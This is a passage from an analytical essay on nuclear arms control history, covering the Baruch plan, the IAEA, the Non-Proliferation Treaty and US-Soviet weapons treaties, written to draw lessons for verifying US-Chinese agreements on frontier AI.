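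A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal prepared the American position. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work and finished in March 1946. They believed inspectors could not keep up with governments that ran their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors. They therefore proposed an international authority that would own the mines and operate every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the scheme collapsed. National governments would keep the safer work, such as running power stations on fuel from the authority. Enforcement would depend more on openness and cooperation than on quick punishment, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, so the scheme could not work without the Soviet Union.

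*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies these plans for lessons about AI, points out two weaknesses in the proposal. The consultants hoped that engineers could make reactor fuel hard to use in a bomb by "denaturing" it with other isotopes, but this proved wrong. They also did not explain what would happen to the bombs the United States already had, probably because any answer would have lost them supporters.

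Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress respected, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan and changed it. On 14 June 1946, he told the commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick [the living] and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He wanted violators to face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted an early survey of Soviet resources. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working.

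Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan with the opposite sequence. Governments would first sign a ban on nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would organise controls only after that. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

This dispute over sequence was about which side would lose if the agreement broke down halfway. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet officials would first disclose where their uranium was and how much they had. If the Americans then withdrew, they would keep the information and all their bombs. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone had the right to check for a secret Soviet programme. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its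 scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue with the agreement.

Earlier American drafts had divided the process into smaller steps. In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, had proposed starting with exchanges of basic science. Inspections would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about materials and factories, and at the end the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Small steps limit how much each side can lose at any one step. But the United States would be giving up bombs and the Soviet Union would be giving up secrecy, and nobody knew how much of one was a fair exchange for the other.

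Baruch spent much of the summer arguing about the veto. Soviet officials expected the Western powers to dominate any new authority and regarded the veto as their protection. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel pointless. They reasoned that if a great power seriously violated the treaty, the treaty would be finished, and the other governments would be free to respond as they liked, including by war, whatever the voting rules were. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had stressed the veto's importance to the American public so often that he had little room to compromise.

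The American monopoly made a deal seem less urgent in Washington than it was. Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about five years later. But many officials, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, assumed that the Soviets might need as long as twenty years. The United States, Britain and Canada were also trying to buy up all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. In July 1946, while diplomats were still debating Baruch's plan, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which forbade Americans to share even industrial nuclear information with other countries until effective safeguards existed.

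Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own. In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined". Mistrust, worsened by Soviet spying and quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, contributed to it. But they find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to Stalin to threaten the survival of his state. And by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they have much better evidence about American thinking than about Soviet thinking.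 Still, we cannot conclude from the episode that trust alone would have saved the plan, since the two governments also lacked a bargain that both wanted.

In June 1947 Soviet diplomats proposed a system of reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes, which Fischer compares to the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty years later. The main difference is that the Soviet system would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected the proposal because they thought its controls were too weak. Given Stalin's views on inspectors, the offer may not have been serious.

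### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb, so the United States had lost its monopoly. Stalin died in March of that year. American officials had concluded that it was too late for complete disarmament, because inspectors could no longer be sure of finding bombs or bomb material that a government had already hidden. American companies had begun to worry about losing the civilian reactor market to the British and the Canadians.

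Eisenhower responded by asking for much less than Baruch had. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he proposed an international agency that would act as a bank, to which governments would contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stocks for distribution to peaceful uses. If the two main powers contributed enough, neither would have enough left for a decisive attack. Eisenhower thought this could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with worldwide inspection. A government could weigh its rival's deliveries without entering the rival's factories.

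The idea was weak because a deposit reveals nothing about what the depositor has kept. Fischer calls it a "technical fix" for something that needed a political decision. The United States eventually pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but almost none of it went to Vienna. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. In *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer writes that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind, the most important being to reverse the arms race, and that by 1957 none was likely to be achieved soon.

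Soviet officials refused to take part at first. They wanted governments to renounce nuclear weapons before anything else, as Gromyko had wanted in 1946. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected, with good technical reason, that spreading reactors would spread the material for bombs. Gerard Smith, an American diplomat, later recalled having to explain to his Secretary of State that Molotov understood the matter better than the Secretary did. When the Soviets asked how the Americans proposed to stop that material from spreading, the best answer they received was that "ways could be found".

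On 1 May 1954 the Americans told the Soviet Union that they would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. They began drafting a statute with Britain, France, Canada and a few uranium-producing countries. With no Soviet deposits to match, they lost interest in the bank and came to see the agency as a clearing house between buyers and suppliers. In 1955 the United States also began signing agreements to help other countries with nuclear research. Senator John Pastore said that if the Soviet Union were first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". The Soviet Union soon offered its own research reactors. The United States had agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had 26 by 1968.

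On 18 July 1955, the day a summit of the four wartime allies opened in Geneva, the Soviet government agreed to join the statute talks. Fischer does not attribute the decision to a single motive. He regards it as part of the first real thaw after the war and thinks it would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years, which supports the view that political relations have to improve first. But staying out had also come to disadvantage the Soviet Union, because the Americans and their friends were writing the rules of an agency that most developing countries expected to need, and Soviet objections from outside had not stopped them.

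### What the statute required

The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the eight original drafters in Washington in February 1956, and the twelve agreed on a text in eight weeks, partly because it required little of them. Members' only legal duty was to pay a share of the budget. A state had to accept safeguards only if it took the agency's help or asked for them, so the American and Soviet governments could both sign without admitting inspectors.

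Soviet diplomats also secured the protection of a veto, which Baruch had tried to remove. At their suggestion, the agency would report matters of international security to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block action. Almost everyone worried about who would control the agency's Board. India proposed a formula that gave lasting seats to the five countries most advanced in nuclear technology and to the leading country in each region not represented among those five. In practice, nine of the twelve drafters gave themselves seats they could expect to keep, and the other three would serve every second year.

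Elisabeth Roehrlich's history *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) centres on the agency's two conflicting tasks, spreading nuclear technology and deterring weapons programmes. The agency has almost no authority to punish offenders, though the Toynbee Prize Foundation's review (2024) says it has none. Under the statute, the Board can cut off the agency's own assistance and ask for the return of materials. The General Conference can suspend a member that persistently breaks the rules, but only if the Board recommends it. Harsher penalties are up to the Security Council.

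American officials recognised the conflict between the two tasks in 1956, while preparing for the conference that would adopt the statute. A task force estimated that watching one medium-sized chemical plant for nuclear material would take forty full-time inspectors. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the United States should abandon its policy of spreading reactors. He decided against it because other suppliers would then take over the trade and care less about where the material ended up.

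India resisted inspection most strongly. Its delegates wanted to leave safeguards out of the statute and settle them case by case later. They also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, the fuel for a reactor India was planning, arguing that the controls would fall only on countries without their own mines. They objected that if the rules followed nuclear material from one generation to the next, a country that accepted help at the start would never be free of inspectors. The physicist Homi Bhabha complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Board, would dominate every state that received assistance. Several other developing countries compared the system to colonialism.

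Bhabha had a point about unequal treatment, because a country that could build its own reactors was exempt from controls that a poorer country would have to accept. But India also had its own reason to want loose rules, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. In the negotiations, India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to what was "relevant to the project", and French and Swiss delegates found a compromise on how much surplus plutonium a country could keep.

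The conference added a sentence, proposed by Thailand, that allowed the agency to apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would ask for inspections. A drafting committee did not bother to work out who would pay for them. The sentence later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including inspections in the nuclear powers themselves.

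A period of better relations had helped the two sides reach an agreement, and the conference approved the statute unanimously on 23 October 1956. Within two weeks Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising, and Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt. Both sides kept the agreement even as relations got worse. Governments went on ratifying the statute, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

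### Years of little inspection

Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official who attended some of the Board's meetings, remarked that the Cold War was fiercer there than at the UN itself. The Board met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958. It spent 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division. The United States had insisted on an American, the former congressman Sterling Cole, as the first Director General, and Soviet delegates feared that he would run the agency as an instrument of American policy.

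Cole's worst defeat came from his own government. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply reactors and fuel to Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, and to let Euratom's inspectors check their use instead of the IAEA's. Cole protested to Eisenhower, and the American member of the Board telegraphed that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But the State Department gave priority to tying West Germany into a united Western Europe. As a result, the agency could not inspect most of Western Europe's nuclear industry, including West Germany's, the one the Soviet Union distrusted most. Soviet delegates therefore had little reason to help build up the agency's inspections and sided with India against them.

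Japan and Canada broke the deadlock in January 1959, when they had the Board approve safeguards for a small transfer of three tons of natural uranium from Canada for a Japanese research reactor. Two years later, the Board adopted its first general safeguards document over Indian and Soviet opposition. It covered reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, which in practice meant research reactors.

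The inspection rules, also from 1961, show how uneasy governments were. A state had to approve each inspector and could withdraw its approval later. The agency normally had to give at least a week's notice, with the inspectors' names, when and where they would arrive, and a list of what they would inspect. The host government could choose their route and send officials to accompany them. A government could hide a good deal in a week, but countries were willing to let foreigners into their most advanced laboratories on these terms. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. The United States volunteered four of its own reactors so that the inspectors could practise on different designs.

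Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, observes that all the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements followed weaker ones. Baker concludes that governments interested in AI treaties should set up a limited system early, with legal powers they can extend quickly. The IAEA's early years support this up to a point. When the political mood changed, the agency already had a safeguards document, a staff and a few years of practice. But the small system did not itself change the mood, and the Soviet Union and India opposed almost every addition to it until 1963.

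### Why both superpowers came to want inspection

In 1961 Soviet officials described the IAEA's safeguards as a spider's web in which capitalists meant to catch the developing countries. In June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend safeguards to reactors of any size. He told a startled Board that his country had always considered them the agency's most important task.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French governor, attributed the change to the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union were looking for things they could agree on, and in August 1963 they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Fischer accepts that this helped, but he also thinks the Soviet leaders had learned from their experience with China. They had trained Chinese scientists and, according to Nikita Khrushchev, had packed a prototype bomb for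 shipment to China before cancelling the shipment at the last moment. By 1963 China was hostile and close to testing a bomb of its own.

But Fischer has "no doubt" that the main cause was West Germany. Its nuclear industry was growing, and some French, German and Italian politicians had discussed acquiring the bomb together. NATO was considering a nuclear force that its members, including West Germany, would share. Stronger international safeguards were a way for the Soviet Union to limit this danger. Fischer bases this on long acquaintance with the people concerned but cites no Soviet document from the time of the decision. Still, the explanation fits later Soviet behaviour well. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material if West Germany did the same.

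American leaders feared that more countries would get nuclear weapons. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and Israel was rumoured to be developing one. President Kennedy spoke of the possibility of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the mid-1970s. Each new nuclear power would have made crises harder to manage and reduced the advantage the United States and the Soviet Union had over other countries. The two governments disagreed about almost everything in Europe, but they had the same reason to prevent West Germany, Japan and others from acquiring nuclear weapons.

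The United States and the Soviet Union could also put pressure on their customers. From the mid-1960s the United States insisted on IAEA inspectors whenever it made or renewed a nuclear agreement, except with Euratom. Every partner but Japan objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and did not know who might come from Vienna. Most gave in because they needed American fuel. The Soviet Union had simply required its customers to promise peaceful use and return the used fuel, so that they could not extract plutonium from it.

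With Soviet support, the agency's powers grew quickly. In 1965 the Board adopted a new safeguards system with no votes against it, then extended it in 1966 to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel and in 1968 to plants that make new fuel. In 1967 ten inspectors tested their methods at a plant in New York State, where they followed ten tons of used fuel through chemical processing and accounted for more than 99.7 per cent of it. By the middle of 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

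The mood on the Board also improved. When Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist, succeeded Cole in 1961, Emelyanov walked out of the hall and said he would not even answer Eklund's letters. The hostility soon passed, and the Soviet Union supported Eklund for four more terms. The change seems to have come mainly from the Soviet government's new interest in his work and from seeing how he did it. His nationality probably helped, but the government had already known he was Swedish when it opposed him.

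### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Until the end of the 1960s the agency safeguarded only particular reactors or shipments of fuel, so a country could have one plant under inspection and leave another, which it had built itself, uninspected. Ireland had proposed a treaty in 1958 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the superpowers could not agree on one while the Americans were still considering a shared NATO nuclear force. After the Americans dropped that plan, which had been the main obstacle, American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical draft treaties in Geneva in August 1967. They left the article on safeguards blank because they had not yet settled how the IAEA and Euratom would divide the work.

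They filled in the article the following January, and governments began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which five countries had done. Nuclear-weapon states that join promise not to help others acquire the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire the bomb and, under Article III, accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed American ratification, but the treaty came into force in March 1970.

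A committee of the Board, open to every member of the agency, then wrote a standard agreement for these "full-scope" safeguards in eight months. Delegates from 48 states took part, and a Hungarian scientist chaired the committee for most of that time. American, Soviet, Canadian and most Eastern European delegates pressed for wide powers for the inspectors. West Germany, its Euratom partners and Japan resisted. These industrial countries would be inspected while their American and British competitors would not, and their officials worried about cost, disruption and commercial espionage.

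The committee's text of March 1971 was a compromise. Each state would keep its own accounts of nuclear material. Japan had wanted the agency only to confirm that a national control system was working, but the superpowers insisted that inspectors also take their own measurements. But on routine visits, inspectors would go only to agreed "strategic points" in each plant and concentrate on material the state had declared. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it had reason to. Iraq later exploited the limited scope of routine inspections.

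Finland, which had helped the agency's staff rehearse the negotiations, was the first to bring such an agreement into force, in February 1972. The states that mattered most to the superpowers took longer. The Euratom countries wanted their own inspectors to do most of the inspecting, with the IAEA making spot checks. The agency refused, and the two organisations agreed that both would inspect. West Germany, the country that most worried the Soviet Union, ratified the treaty in 1975. Its safeguards agreement, which admitted international inspectors, came into force in 1977, fourteen years after Emelyanov's vote.

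### The exemption and China's place in it

The nuclear powers wrote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that none of them had to accept inspection, which is probably the main reason it was possible. Every plan for controls in 1946 and 1947 had applied to the United States and the Soviet Union, and all had failed. The safeguards of 1971 resembled the Soviet offer of 1947, but they did not bind either country.

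The exemption was hard to defend to West Germany and Japan, whose companies would compete with uninspected American ones. In December 1967 President Johnson therefore made the first of the "voluntary offers", and Britain made a similar one within days. The offers' main purpose was to share the burden of inspection and persuade other industrial countries to sign the treaty. The resulting agreements came into force in Britain in 1978, the United States in 1980, France in 1981 and the Soviet Union in 1985.

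The United States invited only members of the UN and its specialised agencies to the 1956 statute conference, which excluded the government in Beijing. The government in Taipei represented China at the IAEA, and Soviet delegates protested this at every General Conference, even after Soviet relations with Beijing had collapsed. In the 1960s Chinese officials denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower plot to keep a nuclear monopoly. The IAEA Board recognised Beijing as the representative of China in 1971, after the UN General Assembly had done so, but China did not join the agency until 1984.

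China signed its own voluntary offer agreement in 1988, and it came into force the next year, before China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The sites the agency has chosen from China's list include a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant. Chinese officials therefore have more than thirty years' experience of admitting international inspectors, but only to nuclear sites that China itself has offered.

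### The conditions that mattered

Three of the conditions concern interest:

- Both superpowers wanted to stop the same third countries from getting the bomb. In 1946 they had no such common aim, and without it the agency of 1957 could do very little. From 1963 it drove almost every extension of safeguards.
- Staying out had a cost. By 1955 the Soviet Union risked losing influence over an agency that would exist anyway, and in the 1960s many smaller countries risked losing their fuel supply.
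- Neither superpower had to disarm or admit inspectors. Baruch's plan would have required both, and the IAEA's statute and the Non-Proliferation Treaty required neither.

Trust had a more limited part:

- Neither superpower trusted the other to keep promises about its own weapons, in 1946 or later. The agency could manage without this trust because it did not check those weapons.
- A thaw in relations came before the Soviet decisions of 1955 and 1963. It seems to have helped governments to reach agreements, which then survived the crises of 1956 and 1968.
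- The agency needed a reputation for neutrality, which it did not have under its first Director General. It gained one slowly after 1961, largely by doing work that both superpowers had come to want.

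## How the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons

The closer precedent for US-Chinese restraint on frontier AI is the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons. Neither country would take the other's word, so each treaty needed a substitute for trust. The substitutes changed considerably between 1955 and 2010, though one important treaty had none.

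### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told him this was a scheme for spying. The United States would have learned more from the exchange, because Soviet officials could already find out a lot about American forces from newspapers, published maps and congressional hearings, while American officials knew little about Soviet forces. Soviet leaders regarded that ignorance as a military asset, as they had when Baruch asked for a survey of Soviet resources in 1946.

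The United States then took the photographs without permission. Its U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from July 1956 until Soviet air defences shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August, the first capsule of film returned by an American spy satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The Soviet Union at first protested against spy satellites, but it dropped the objection soon after launching its own in 1962. Within eight years of the summit, each government could photograph the other's bases, although no agreement allowed it.

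### The quarrel over test inspections

Nuclear tests were the first thing the United States and the Soviet Union seriously tried to limit. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with almost double the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm grew through the decade, but American officials worried that the Soviet Union would sign a ban and keep testing in secret.

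In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to find out whether a nuclear test ban could be verified. They studied four methods of detection: collecting radioactive debris from the air, recording pressure waves, recording tremors in the ground, and picking up the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts, or how an international organisation would decide that a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection.

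The day after the experts finished their technical talks, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The three governments opened negotiations on 31 October, and their moratorium lasted nearly three years without any agreed checks. This is good evidence for holding technical talks first. But new American data soon suggested, wrongly, that the experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell an underground test from an earthquake. Opponents of a ban thought up elaborate ways to cheat. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled that American officers had even suggested the Soviets might test behind the moon (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

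Test-ban negotiators spent years arguing over how many times a year foreigners could visit the sites of tremors that might have been nuclear tests. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits, while the United States wanted 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961 and walked out of the three-power talks in January 1962, after 353 meetings.

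Twenty visits would have covered about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies roughly a hundred tremors a year. Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden ten tests among a hundred tremors, and inspectors had chosen which ones to visit at random. Their chance of reaching at least one test site would have been about nine in ten with 20 visits, about even with seven, the American request by February 1963, and a little over one in four with three. Inspectors would have improved these odds by visiting the most suspicious tremors first, although they might also have reached a test site and found no evidence of a test. The difference between three and seven visits mattered, but even three would have put a long series of secret tests at some risk of discovery.

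McNamara argued that a treaty with imperfect checks was less dangerous to the United States than leaving every country free to test nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, disagreed, and conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted checks that nobody could evade.

Khrushchev had another reason to refuse inspections. He later wrote that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." If that is true, the Soviet Union might have refused inspections even if it had meant to keep every promise, because an honest inspector would have revealed how few weapons it had.

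The two sides also argued about who would run the system. The Western draft put a single administrator in charge. Soviet negotiators wanted a three-man body that could not favour either side, and for long periods they also demanded a veto over inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to its published documents from the Kennedy years, Khrushchev said the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". An AI agency with authority over American and Chinese laboratories would also be a third party. The three-man body would have met Khrushchev's complaint about bias, but if all three members had to agree, either side could have blocked its decisions.

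### Cuba, the hotline and the treaty of 1963

The moratorium had ended by the time of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Khrushchev and Kennedy both wrote of arms control in the letters that ended the crisis. On 19 December Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year, believing that he was accepting an American proposal. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side understood that two to four inspections would be enough, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Kennedy was privately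 willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

During the Cuban missile crisis, important messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and decode, and Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance over Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". Neither had to check that the other was complying, because a government that didn't use the line would mostly harm itself. The link didn't limit any weapons, but leaders on both sides used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their forces were doing.

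When American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators therefore gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests and took up a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They finished it in ten days, and the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

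The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty could work without trust because the tests it banned are hard to hide. Fallout from an explosion in the open air drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it, so the treaty needed no inspectors on anyone's territory. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States improved its ability to detect tests and kept up an energetic programme of underground tests. Each party could also withdraw if another country's tests threatened its security.

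The Soviet Union had rejected American proposals for a limited ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so easy detection alone does not explain why Khrushchev agreed to one in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis and Kennedy's conciliatory speech in June probably helped persuade him. Both countries had also just finished large series of tests. Khrushchev had quarrelled with Mao, and Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to sign. Kennedy hoped a ban would hold back China's bomb, so both governments had a third country in mind, as they did when they strengthened the IAEA.

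The Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because the two powers kept testing underground for almost three more decades. Some of those tests leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the treaty forbade. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) show that officials on both sides knew this and kept public criticism to a minimum under a "gentlemen's agreement". They found it useful to overlook breaches that gave neither side an advantage.

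### Counting missiles from space, 1972

In May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and limited those on submarines. Relations had improved since the 1960s, and Brezhnev went ahead with the summit even though Nixon had ordered the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks earlier.

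Both agreements relied on "national technical means", a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Satellites had already proved useful by 1967, when President Johnson said their photographs had shown that the United States was building weapons it did not need, out of fear of Soviet forces that did not exist. The negotiators chose what to limit largely based on what satellites could see. Analysts can count silos in satellite photographs because silos are large concrete structures that take many months to build, but they cannot count the warheads inside. The Interim Agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads, and over the next decade both sides added thousands of warheads by putting several on each missile.

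Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons in ways that would prevent checking. These promises helped each side observe the other's forces without either having to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union remained secretive in other ways. Its delegation did not provide an official count of its missiles, and the negotiators used American figures for both sides.

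The treaties created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle complaints, and American and Soviet officials met there in private at least twice a year. In 1973 the Americans asked about new silos that seemed to exceed the limit. The Soviet side said the silos were for launch control, and further evidence convinced the Americans. Soviet officials complained in turn about the shelters that American crews put over silos during building work, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. An agency with a public board might have found these disputes harder to settle, because each government would have been defending itself in public.

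The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate imperfect checks because of the arsenals they already had. Each side had more than a thousand missiles and very little defence against the other's, so a few dozen hidden launchers would not have let either win a war. The gain from cheating was therefore small, and even a modest chance of detection could outweigh it. That would not be true of AI if a secret six-month lead brought a decisive military advantage.

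### Inspectors at the missile plants

The Soviet Union finally admitted American inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

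Satellites could not have verified the ban well enough, because many of the missiles travelled on trucks and a government could hide spare ones in a shed. The two governments therefore exchanged detailed lists of their missiles and the sites where they kept them. Inspectors checked the lists at the start, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits to listed sites, 20 a year at first and fewer later. Once the inspectors had named a site, the host government had nine hours to get them there.

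For up to 13 years, American inspectors lived near the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors lived near one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans needed to examine what left the factory.

Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, had abandoned the old Soviet view of inspection. He wanted to spend less on weapons, and he thought secrecy encouraged Western governments to assume the worst about Soviet forces. He tried openness where less was at stake. In the summer of 1986, American seismologists from a private group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. That September, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on its territory. In this case, political change came before the inspectors, as the people who want talks first would expect.

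Early in 1987, American negotiators asked for the right to inspect almost any suspicious site, which they had long assumed Moscow would refuse. When Soviet negotiators began to agree, American intelligence officials and arms companies realised that Soviet inspectors could visit secret American sites, and by August Washington had reduced its demand. Most of the visits the final treaty allowed were to places on the agreed lists.

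The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required very little trust, although Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". It also made stronger inspections easier to negotiate later. Baker notes that the two governments inspected intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. The long-range inspections came with START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. Baker knows of no major failure in the inspected missile treaties, whose checks detected the few known attempts at serious cheating.

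Detecting a violation did not always end it. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, whose inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Two treaties the Soviet Union broke

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the missile agreements. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons but has no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and thought germ weapons had little military use.

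The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded about two years later, became the centre of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years over whether to believe them. The full scale of the programme emerged only when senior scientists defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) blame the convention's lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports in *Governing dual-use technologies*, which compares security agreements with AI in mind.

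The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical support for Dodge and Hochberg's warning about AI treaties. The Soviet Union signed a ban, watched the United States comply and used the time to build up forbidden knowledge. The damage to the United States was limited because it had not given up anything it considered essential. It would have much more to lose by slowing work on AI while China secretly continued. The lack of checks also left the Soviets free to suspect the Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, wrote that he had long believed the United States had a secret programme of its own.

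The second violation was easier to see. The ABM Treaty required each country to build new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could also guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The Americans raised the matter repeatedly in the commission without success. In 1987 Gorbachev let American congressmen tour the site. In October 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union never finished building it.

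Satellites detected the violation before the radar could operate, but the Soviet government took six years to admit it. The delay was tolerable because a radar of that size takes many years to build and would not have been a working defence by itself. If a commission took six years to rule on a frontier model, the model would be several generations out of date by then.

### After New START

Inspections of long-range forces continued, with one gap, until 2020. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspection visits a year. The negotiators even specified the inspectors' flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The visits continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so inspections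 can survive a severe decline in relations once both sides are used to them.

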